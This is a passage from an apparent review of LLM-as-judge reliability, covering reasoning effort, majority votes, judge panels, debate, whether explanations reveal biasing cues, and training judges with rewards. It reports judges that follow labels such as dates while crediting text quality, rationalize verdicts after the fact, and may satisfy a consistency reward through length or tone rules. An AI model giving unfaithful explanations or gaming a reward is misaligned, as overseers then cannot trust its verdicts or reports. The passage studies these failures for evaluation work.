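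More reasoning effort did help GPT-OSS-120B, whose agreement with the experts rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting on a different set of 200 proofs. But most proofs in the benchmark fail, and on the set used for Gemini, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. At minimal effort, GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have done little better than a judge that always gives the same answer, whereas Gemini's default of about 2,400 reasoning tokens was probably enough for it to judge as well as it could. More reasoning seems to help most when a judge starts with too little to do the task.

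### How reasoning can strengthen a wrong verdict

More reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges between 10 and 8,192 tokens to mark answers. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96.0% of the time with 10 tokens but only 85.5% with 8,192. The new errors were concentrated on solutions whose reasoning was partly correct but whose final answer was wrong. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the result instead of checking the answer independently. This is an example of what Reason calls countersigns among signs, because the more correct steps the judge reads closely, the more evidence it has for the wrong verdict.

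The opposite happened on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% with 10 tokens to 94.6% with the larger allowance. The judge has to work through the sentence to answer these questions, and 10 tokens are too few for that. The effect of reasoning therefore depends partly on whether the judge works out the answer itself, which helps, or retraces somebody else's argument, which can do harm.

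Shen and Yao tested more directly whether reasoning preserves a first impression. They asked models to answer questions immediately, then again with full reasoning. Depending on the question set, 26% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's wrong first answers reappeared unchanged after reasoning. For a model with 80 billion parameters, the range was 32% to 59%. These repeats don't prove that the reasoning merely elaborated on the first answer, because a model that lacked the relevant knowledge would also give the same wrong answer twice. But at least a third of the wrong answers changed, so the first answer does not always determine the final one.

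Sometimes a judge reaches the right verdict before the cue changes it. Wang and colleagues describe R1 first evaluating answers independently, then noticing that the claimed majority disagrees and revising its criteria until the majority seems right. Brown and colleagues' Claude judges likewise wrote down correct conclusions before deferring to a false note. Neither hypothesis quite describes this. The judge has noticed that its own result contradicts the cue, but gives that result too little weight. More reasoning would not necessarily fix this and could give the judge more chances to reconsider a correct verdict.

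### Fewer changes without a weaker cue

Reasoning may also reduce the number of changed verdicts without weakening the cue at all. Huang's model of yes-or-no answers shows how. Applied to a judge comparing two answers, it gives the probability of choosing answer A as

P(A) = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is how far the judge leans towards A on the merits, m is how strongly the cue pushes the verdict, and s is how undecided the judge is. The sign is plus when the cue favours A and minus when it favours B. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces nearly the same verdict every time.

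Suppose reasoning lowers s from 0.4 to 0.1 but leaves the cue's push at 0.2. If A is clearly better (θ = 0.5), moving the cue from B to A then raises the probability of choosing A by 5 percentage points instead of 17. If the answers are close (θ = 0.1), the same move raises it by 68 points instead of 24. The judge becomes more decisive, but when the answers are close, it now usually chooses the one with the cue.

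Huang found one model where this matters, Claude Opus 5. At maximum reasoning, it had small pulls on every measure, but its s was only 0.03. Its choices were so firm that the dilemmas could not show how susceptible it still was. Reasoning could therefore appear to reduce bias on a benchmark with mostly clear winners and increase it on one with mostly close pairs, even with the same judge and cue.

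## Repeated verdicts and panels of judges

A developer can ask a judge the same question several times and take the majority verdict or the average score. This should remove most slips but not the mistakes that the judge makes every time, so the benefit depends on how much of the judge's error recurs.

### What a majority vote does to an error

Suppose a judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one and prefers the incorrect one with probability p. Let Z be 1 when it makes this error and 0 when it doesn't. The mean of Z is p. Because Z² = Z, its variance is p − p², so the expected error splits into two parts:

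p = p² + p(1 − p).

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) studies models that rank their own solutions. It splits p, the probability that a judge is wrong about a pair of solutions, into systematic error, p², and variance, p(1 − p). A judge that is always wrong about a pair has only systematic error. If it is wrong one time in ten, the systematic error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09.

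Voting changes p itself. With an odd number of votes k, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j > k/2.

A majority vote of five cuts an error rate of 0.3 to about 0.16 but raises one of 0.8 to about 0.94. More votes push any error rate p below one half towards 0, so enough of them would also remove the p² part of the error, which is 0.09 when p is 0.3. They push any rate above one half towards 1, so voting can't fix the pairs that the judge gets wrong more often than right.

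A judge with a 0.3 chance of error on half its pairs and a 0.8 chance on the other half would be wrong 55% of the time, whether it used a single verdict or the majority of five. Taking the majority would cut the average variance of its verdicts by almost half, from 0.185 to 0.096, making them much steadier but no more accurate.

Voting can also strengthen a cue's effect. If a fake citation raises the error rate of a single verdict on a pair from 0.3 to 0.6, an increase of 30 percentage points, the error rate of a five-vote majority rises by 52 points. If it raises the single-verdict rate from 0.05 to 0.2, an increase of 15 points, the majority's error rate rises by only 6. Huang's model predicts this pattern for a judge that reasoning has made more decisive.

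### Models ranking their own solutions

Buvanesh and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths, programming and reasoning puzzles. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and then rated them in random groups of four. The researchers averaged each solution's ratings over up to 20 rounds, and ran the whole procedure 20 times to see how often each incorrect solution scored at least as high as each correct one.

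Variance kept falling with more rounds, while systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance dropped by 19% to 28% and systematic error changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the total. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

That last figure is less informative than the amount of error left after averaging. Unlimited averaging settles the order of any two solutions whose expected ratings differ, so nearly all the error that remains has to be systematic. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of the maths pairs and 23% of the programming pairs. Across both models and all three kinds of problem, the share of problems where the top-rated solution was correct was 14.3 percentage points lower than the share with at least one correct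 solution. These figures count ties as errors, so the judge may have had no preference in some of the misranked pairs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on command-line tasks. Its systematic error levelled off, and when it chose among eight attempts, its score stayed about 9 points below a perfect judge's. It compared summaries of the attempts, and the summaries may have left out the decisive details.

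Rule-based mistakes should count as systematic error, but so should recurring errors from missing knowledge, which are likely in tasks that test whether a solution is correct. The experiment included no fake citations or padding, and random grouping also shuffled the order of the solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues think it plausible that self-preference and sensitivity to order would appear as systematic error, but they did not test this. One test would be to add a cue to the incorrect solutions and measure how much the systematic error rises.

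One of their examples shows that a recurring error need not come from missing knowledge. A maths problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy given equations. The equations allow two products, 576 and 1/576. One solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, so it found only 576. When GPT-OSS-20B rated this solution alone, it gave full marks in 19 of 20 ratings. When it rated the same solution in random groups of four, it gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 in 17 of 20 ratings. One of these groups included a solution that had reached 1/576. The judge compared the two results and identified that the problem required the numbers only to be positive, not greater than 1.

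GPT-OSS-20B could evidently detect the mistake, but rating the solution alone did not prompt it to check. This resembles the account of human reasoning in which people stop to reflect when two answers conflict. Showing the model a rival answer created that conflict, but asking it the same question 20 times did not.

### How many votes are enough

Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fifth of RuVerBench, their benchmark of single rubric items. Six judges assessed each item nine times. On research reports, voting raised balanced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The table shows the change in points on coding trajectories, compared with a single vote.

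| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that three to five votes give most of the gain, although GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B gained about another point from further votes. Under the formula for majority votes, returns diminish because few votes are enough for items the judge usually gets right, and more votes hardly help when it is nearly undecided. For example, an error rate of 0.45 only falls to 0.41 after five votes.

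GPT-OSS-120B got worse with majority voting because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the items. On these, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of five 4.4%. The figure for nine votes is 0% by definition, because Peng and colleagues selected the items that the majority of those same nine runs got wrong. The 3.6-point loss may also come from very few verdicts, because the subset contains so few unmet coding items.

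### Whether different judges make different mistakes

A developer can also give each vote to a different judge. The majority verdict is then wrong when most of the judges are wrong about the same item, so a panel helps if its members make mistakes on different items.

Peng and colleagues found that LLM judges largely make different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared an average of only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Other results seem to contradict this. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each altered prompt tends to change verdicts, once for the LLM judges of 2026 and once for the typed decision models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, but would have repeated only about 50% if their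 errors had been independent.

Two judges can have the same chance of error on every item and still make mostly different errors. Suppose every judge gets a risky item wrong 40% of the time and any other item wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other judges. If a fifth of all items are risky, each judge is wrong on 12% of items. Two judges are both wrong on 3.4% of items, and at least one of them is wrong on about 21%, so they share only about a sixth of their errors.

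Lukassen and colleagues' figures for pairs of judges are similar to this example. When a cue changed the verdict of one 2026 LLM judge, it changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. If overlap means the share of affected items that the two judges have in common, it is about 18% here, between Peng and colleagues' two figures. The correlation of 0.95 is much higher because it compares whole groups of judges, which averages out chance and the quirks of individual models.

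By the same measure, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would share about 4% of their errors by chance, so an overlap of 16% is low but well above chance. It would be useful to compare this with the overlap between two runs of one judge, which would also be below 100%.

Differences in strictness, such as those between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, further reduce the overlap in errors. A strict judge wrongly fails items that the output meets, and a lenient judge wrongly passes items that it doesn't meet, so the two never err on the same item. By contrast, a cue such as an angry tone biases nearly all current judges in the same direction.

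The 96% is also an extreme case, since it covers only 84 errors, which the study chose because Jev's confidence was high. Several people had rated 72 of the chosen items, and they disagreed on 62 of them, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

How similarly judges respond depends on the cue. The table shows how often a cue changed one 2026 LLM judge's verdict when it had changed another judge's verdict and when it had not.

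| Cue | Other judge's verdict changed | Other judge's verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 81% | 10% |
| Citation on the better answer | 60% | 23% |
| Padding on the better answer | 46% | 10% |
| Citation on the worse answer | 42% | 18% |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 16% | 9% |
| Answers swapped | 14% | 9% |

Panels therefore seem to help least with the cues that still affect judges most. A mixed panel would do little against an emotional tone, because most of its members would make the same mistake. It could outvote the occasional reversal after a swap, but the judges of 2026 make few of those beyond chance.

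### How much a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, Kohli took the majority of 100 human labels as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

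n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. However many judges joined at this correlation, the panel could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

On the main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences and on pairs of answers from RewardBench, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 points lower than the best judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, the panel was wrong on 9% of items. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, so disagreeing with the human majority is not always a mistake.

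In this test, asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.46, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check synthetic labels for online shopping, found a similar 2.6 effective votes, but its panel beat every individual judge. Whether a panel is worthwhile therefore depends on its members' accuracy as well as the number of effective votes, because a majority vote counts weak and strong judges equally. Kohli's panel did beat its average member by about 4.5 points on the main dataset. That may be the fairer comparison for a developer who has no correct labels with which to identify the best judge.

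Judges from different companies don't reliably make different errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, family made little difference, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

Buvanesh and colleagues reduced errors more by replacing the judge than a panel usually does. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of Qwen itself, the ranking error fell from 17% to 7% in maths and from 23% to 13% in programming. The larger Qwen3.5-9B also made fewer errors than Qwen3.5-4B, so the improvement probably comes more from the judge's ability than from its different origin. Gemma-4-E4B, which was about as error-prone as Qwen3.5-4B in programming, disagreed with it on 13.9% of pairs, but both were wrong together on roughly 15%, about three times as many as if their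 errors were independent.

### Debate and meta-judges

The judges in a panel can also read each other's verdicts. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such arrangements with four older models. In the first, a debate, a judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge could revise it, for up to three rounds. In the second, a meta-judge read the verdicts of two to four judges and either selected one or wrote its own. In both, every model saw the cue.

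Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. The first round of debate made verdicts less robust in all nine pairings of judge and critic. On MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a change to the prompt fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the answers swapped places, 8 when one was padded and 4 when the prompt included a claim of majority support. Two more rounds of debate did not restore robustness.

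The study does not establish this, because it did not measure how often a debate reaches a different verdict when rerun on the same input. A debate produces several texts, any of which can vary by chance, and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. The study also tested the effect of asking for reasoning before the verdict, a change that favours neither answer. Robustness to that change fell by 10 points, more than for any of the three cues, so debate may have made verdicts less stable in general.

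Meta-judges were about as robust as single judges. When they read all four judges' verdicts, they tended to be slightly better than a single judge at resisting a swap in answer order, but slightly worse at resisting a claimed majority opinion. That makes sense if the four judges reacted differently to order but shared a tendency to follow the majority.

The choice of critic also matters. Ma and colleagues tried a critic that used Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method for making a model's output independent of answer order. After three rounds of debate with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 79% without debate and 65% after debating a copy of itself.

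## Whether a judge's explanation reveals the cue

Mistakes are harder to notice than slips because the person does exactly what they planned to do. Darby quotes Reason's further point that the ideal plan may be unknown, so mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain "a matter of debate" once found. People who oversee a judge may still hope to find its mistakes in its written explanations.

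An explanation should expose slips better than mistakes. If a judge argues for answer B and then names A, a reader can see the mismatch. If it picks the wrong answer because of a label and then praises that answer's clarity, the explanation and the verdict agree, so a reader can find the mistake only if the judge mentions the label.

### Labels that explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how often judges' explanations reveal the cue. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added invented labels to each pair, for example that one text was from 2025 and the other from 1950, or that a human wrote one and a language model the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which text was better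 and briefly explained why. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

GPT-4o chose the first answer to the ELI5 questions 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. On the stories, the shift was 16 points. Gemini's shifts were 16 points on the questions and 4 on the stories. Authorship labels affected Gemini most. It chose the first story 22 points more often when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model than when the labels were swapped. With only 100 pairs per test, shifts of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

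None of the explanations mentioned a label. Many didn't need to, since the labels didn't affect those verdicts, but some should have. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict after the swap. For each of these pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without labels. Setting chance aside, the date therefore decided at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, and GPT-4o attributed all of them to the quality of the text.

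The prompt may have encouraged the judges to leave the cue out of their explanations. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. Preferring the more recent answer to a factual question can also be a sound rule, but a judge that applies it should mention the date in its explanation.

### Changing the labels on equivalent texts

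Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, removed the difference in quality. In most of their tests, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. The five judges were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saw each pair in five conditions:

- without labels
- with labels crediting one summary to a language model and the other to older software
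- with the same labels swapped
- with a placebo, a credible-looking badge that carries no information
- with the swapped labels, followed by a correction

A judge passes the test when the cue C does not change the probability of verdict r given the pair of texts X, so that Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X). Its explanations should also stay the same in whatever respects the experimenter measures.

After the correction, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Judges that first had to write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes alone, changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the revisions as a sign that labels drive verdicts. However, the judges were never asked to look again without new labels, so some may have changed their verdict just because they were asked twice.

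Another result suggests that the judges weren't following the labels. When the direct judges saw the original labels, all the movement in their verdicts was towards the summary the labels favoured, but when they saw the swapped labels, almost none of the movement was. If they were following the labels, their verdicts should have moved towards the favoured summary both times. The pattern would instead fit a judge that leans towards the same summary whenever any labels appear.

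The study also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. It converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance between two lists as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is their cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. These values may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, another measure the study defines. In a separate test with padded summaries, the distance for direct verdicts was a more plausible 0.14 to 0.18.

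That padding test is more useful to an overseer. The wording of the explanations matched the cue in 30% to 55% of cases when judges gave direct verdicts, and in 48% to 70% when they had to reason through criteria such as completeness and fluency. The study reports no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between judges mean little. Tapwal and colleagues suspected that judges reward length and call it "detail", or reward an assertive tone and call it "precision". GPT-4 did something similar in 2023, when it described whichever answer came first as more detailed. Such an explanation reflects the cue but presents it as a merit, so the reader has to check the answer to learn whether the merit is real.

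### Explanations that agree with the verdict

Some audits check whether a judge's explanation supports its own verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) had five models decide whether programs met written requirements. Each requirement appeared once with correct code and once with faulty code. GPT-4o then compared the explanations with the verdicts and found 61 contradictions in its own judgments, 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 158 in Mistral Small 3.1's, out of roughly 2,800 judgments per model.

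Each model's contradictions between verdict and explanation mostly went in one direction, which suggests a default verdict rather than a slip. GPT-4o rejected code that it approved in its explanation in 93% of its contradictions, and Gemini accepted code that it criticised in 88%. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model may have worked out the answer only after giving its verdict.

Contradictions are a small part of the problem, because the models explained thousands of their errors quite consistently. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In almost half, the model claimed a logic error that did not exist, and in 14% it demanded something the requirement did not contain. A consistency check would pass most of these explanations. A reader can spot the added demand by comparing the explanation with the requirement, much as Peng and colleagues found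 judges' errors by reading their justifications. Explanations therefore seem to reveal misapplied rubrics better than cues, since a judge has to discuss the criteria anyway.

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still misdiagnose the bug. When the models rightly rejected faulty code, their explanations nearly always described the symptom, but matched the recorded bug type in only 38% to 75% of cases. These match rates understate the quality of the explanations. In one example, the judge correctly identified the condition that ended a loop too early, but this counted as a mismatch because the judge called the bug missing logic and the benchmark's label was "wrong value".

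*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a critique's agreement with the verdict is weak evidence of what caused the verdict. Two judges marked medical and scientific answers against single rubric items, writing a critique either before or after the verdict. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than those written before it, even though they could not have influenced it. The judge was justifying a decision it had already made, which is easy because most answers have some merits and some faults.

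Asking for an explanation can still change the verdict. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36% of the correct programs in one benchmark when it only had to answer yes or no, and 74% when it also had to explain its answer afterwards. GPT-4o gave its verdict before writing the explanation, so the request alone must have made it stricter.

A reason written before the verdict may not have caused it either. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check performance reviews and career statements against rubric items. The required output listed a justification before the answer. Each judge assessed each text 90 times at the most repeatable setting. Over 99% of the verdicts agreed, but the reasons often differed. For two items that set a word limit, the judges gave their most common word count in only 19% and 30% of runs. If a judge counts 185 words in one run and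 192 in the next, and passes the text both times under a limit of 200, the exact count did not decide the verdict, though a rough sense of the length may have.

On items about style or tone, the most common reason appeared in 35% to 83% of runs. This variation is less suspicious, because a judge that calls a statement action-oriented can cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both may be good evidence.

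To test whether a stated reason caused the verdict, an experimenter has to change the feature that the reason names. Suppose a judge picks answer B and gives clarity as the reason, but B also contains a fake citation. The experimenter can make B less clear while keeping the citation, then restore the clarity and remove the citation. If only the second change reverses the verdict, the citation caused the verdict, even if the judge's explanation sounds plausible.

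### Cues that the judge mentions and follows anyway

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up to *The Silent Judge*, tested six judges with more kinds of labels. Most of its figures for GPT-4o, including both date shifts, match the earlier ones, so it adds little independent evidence about that model. Two of the other judges, however, often mentioned the labels. The table gives the shift towards the newer text for date labels and towards the author labelled as Black for ethnicity labels.

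| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift, points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date | Stories | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ethnicity | Answers | 0 | 25% |
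| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |

About half of Gemma's and Qwen's explanations for factual answers mentioned the date, and both models still strongly favoured the newer text. For stories, the explanations almost never mentioned it, but the shifts were nearly as large. Whether a judge's explanations reveal a cue may therefore depend on the kind of task.

These rates do not show whether the mentions came from the verdicts the label changed. A judge can also mention a cue to dismiss it, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did with a claimed majority.

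Training a model to reason may make it mention cues more often. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged the influence of an artificial cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for models built on the same base without reasoning training. The models were answering questions, not judging. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also suggests that the advantage may not extend to biases without an explicit external sign. In a judge, these would include a preference for a certain style.

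A judge can also notice a countersign and explain it away. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) call this forced rationalization in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They asked nine reasoning models to grade, from 0 to 3, maths solutions with the right answer but flawed steps. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4% of these. One solution invoked a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to work out how many of 60 toy vehicles were trucks. GPT-6 Astra noted that the solution's invented principles justified nothing, but gave it full marks because the rest implied a valid equation.

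Whether that was a mistake is debatable, as Reason would expect. The solution does describe 20 as the number that, added to its double, makes 60, so GPT-6 Astra's reading was generous but not absurd. Evidence from inside the models is stronger than any single explanation a judge gives. In open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activity produced by the correct final answer with activity produced by a wrong one, and the verdicts flipped at substantial rates. The judges were evidently using the final answer to grade the steps. The rule that a right answer comes from sound reasoning works for most solutions, but the test used only solutions where it fails.

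A cue is easiest to check when the judge both mentions and follows it. An overseer can search the explanations for the label, then rerun those cases without the label. The rerun is necessary because many mentions are harmless. A search for ethnicity would flag almost half of Qwen's explanations of factual answers, although the label hardly changed Qwen's overall choices.

The same search would find nothing in GPT-4o's explanations, even though the date changed at least 30 of its verdicts. An overseer can't tell from the explanations alone whether a judge ignored a cue or followed it without saying so. To find out, the overseer has to swap or remove the cue in a sample of cases, including some where the explanation seems sound, and see whether the verdict changes.

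## Training, prompts and procedures that change the judge's rules

An overseer who cannot find the cue in a judge's explanation can still try to stop that cue from deciding the verdict. The table groups the main remedies by what they act on.

| Acts on | Examples |
|---|---|
| The cue | Hide the authors' names, score each answer alone, strip the formatting |
| The rule | Tell the judge to ignore the cue, or train it with a reward that the rule cannot earn |
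| The countersign | Give the judge exact criteria, a reference answer or a critique of its first verdict |
| The finished verdict | Judge in both orders and discard verdicts that change, or adjust the scores |

Instructing the judge is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work reliably, and training can change a judge much more. Wang and colleagues' warnings worked for only some cues. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025), telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid specific biases changed its results on four cues by −0.5 to +2.4 points.

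### Training a judge to reason about its verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. To train a judge this way, developers need pairs of answers with a known winner.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, each with one better and one worse. For 17,000 everyday requests, the worse answer was a model's response to an altered version of the request. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. The judges, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote out their thinking and then named a winner, earning a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 59.2% for the 8B judge and from 65.7% to 72.9%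 for the 70B judge.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had scored. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for ranking them as GPT-4 did and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can earn up to 1 more for matching GPT-4's scores and 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. Correct formatting earns another point. The reward does not take into account the order in which the answers are presented.

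Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge kept 84.5% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, up from 77.1% before training. The improvement came from pairs in which it favoured the first answer, whose share fell from 13.0% to 5.4%. The share in which it favoured the second stayed at about 10%. The judge therefore went from leaning 3 points towards the first answer to leaning almost 5 points towards the second, although Chen and colleagues call the result more balanced.

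Some of their results suggest that reasoning itself helps. They compared the judge with a version of the same model that had learned to copy GPT-4's scores directly. In the subject area where the most comparisons needed reasoning, the reasoning judge scored 4.5 points higher on F1, which combines precision and recall. In the area where the fewest did, the two scored the same. In the other three areas, the gain was between these two and grew with the share of comparisons that needed reasoning. But adding a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left agreement with human verdicts unchanged at 78.3% and lowered F1 by almost 4 points.

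### A reward for the same verdict in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a reward that targets position bias. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the better answer both times.

The consistency reward changes the judge's incentives when the judge cannot tell which of two answers is better. If the order is random and only correct verdicts are rewarded, "pick the first" earns 1/2 on average, as does any other rule, so training gives the judge no reason to drop its default. Under the consistency reward, "pick the first" earns 0 because it is always wrong in one of the two orders. On average, guessing separately each time earns 1/4, and picking the same answer both times, for whatever reason, earns 1/2.

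The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness. If a₁ and a₂ are a judge's accuracies in the two response orders and c is the share of pairs it gets right in both, then it is right in exactly one order on a₁ + a₂ − 2c of the pairs and wrong in both on 1 − a₁ − a₂ + c. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that learned from the same training pairs by a different method.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
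|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| Correctness reward, one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| Correctness reward, both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| Consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| EvalPlanner | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% |

The ordinary reward for correct verdicts made the judge better at telling better answers from worse ones, and nearly all the pairs whose verdicts stopped depending on answer order were now judged correctly in both orders. Showing the judge both orders without changing the reward added almost nothing. The consistency reward then reduced order-dependence by another 11 points, but slightly more than half of the pairs this made consistent were now judged wrongly in both orders, and average accuracy did not rise.

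Whitehouse and colleagues correctly report the rise from 39.1% to 43.9% as a gain in position-consistent accuracy, but a developer who reads only that column would think the judge had improved more than it has. Less dependence on order does not guarantee higher accuracy. EvalPlanner depended on order much less than the original Llama but was slightly less accurate.

An undecided judge can earn the consistency reward with any rule that depends on the answers' content, including "pick the longer one", so the reward may replace a default based on position with one based on length or tone. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test those cues. A padding test on the judges in the third and fourth rows of the table, which differ only in their reward, would show whether this happens.

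### Is it the reasoning or the reward?

All the J1 judges wrote out their reasoning, so comparing them cannot show what reasoning contributes. Measuring that would require a judge trained on the same pairs and rewards to give only a verdict.

The nearest substitute is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to reason from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs, with no special training in judging. Its accuracy on PPE Correctness was 58.4%, almost as high as J1's 59.2%. On JudgeBench, however, it judged only 30.5% of pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 32.3% for the original Llama and 42.0% for J1. The 70-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. On a third set, which tests precise instructions such as word limits, learning to reason raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 30.2% to 40.9%. General reasoning ability thus seems to explain much of J1's accuracy, but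 it doesn't reliably make verdicts independent of order.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges that had been trained to reason. Changing the order of the answers changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 points on an instruction-following set, so the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other on at least 46% of the pairs. The accuracy of two versions of RM-R1 changed by 10 to 12 points on a different set. The paper's own judge stayed stable, which the paper attributes partly to randomising the order during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because J1's smaller judge was also trained on randomly ordered pairs and still reversed more than a third of its verdicts.

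*ConsistRM* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement training with training that uses the consistency of the judge's own outputs to choose better labels. It counts a verdict as correct only if the verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped. By this measure, ordinary training improved a judge by 1.4 points, and consistency-based training improved it by 5.3.

### Scoring each answer alone

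Whitehouse and colleagues used pairs of answers to train a judge that sees only one answer at a time, so it cannot favor an answer for being shown first. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 and was rewarded if the better answer in the pair got the higher score.

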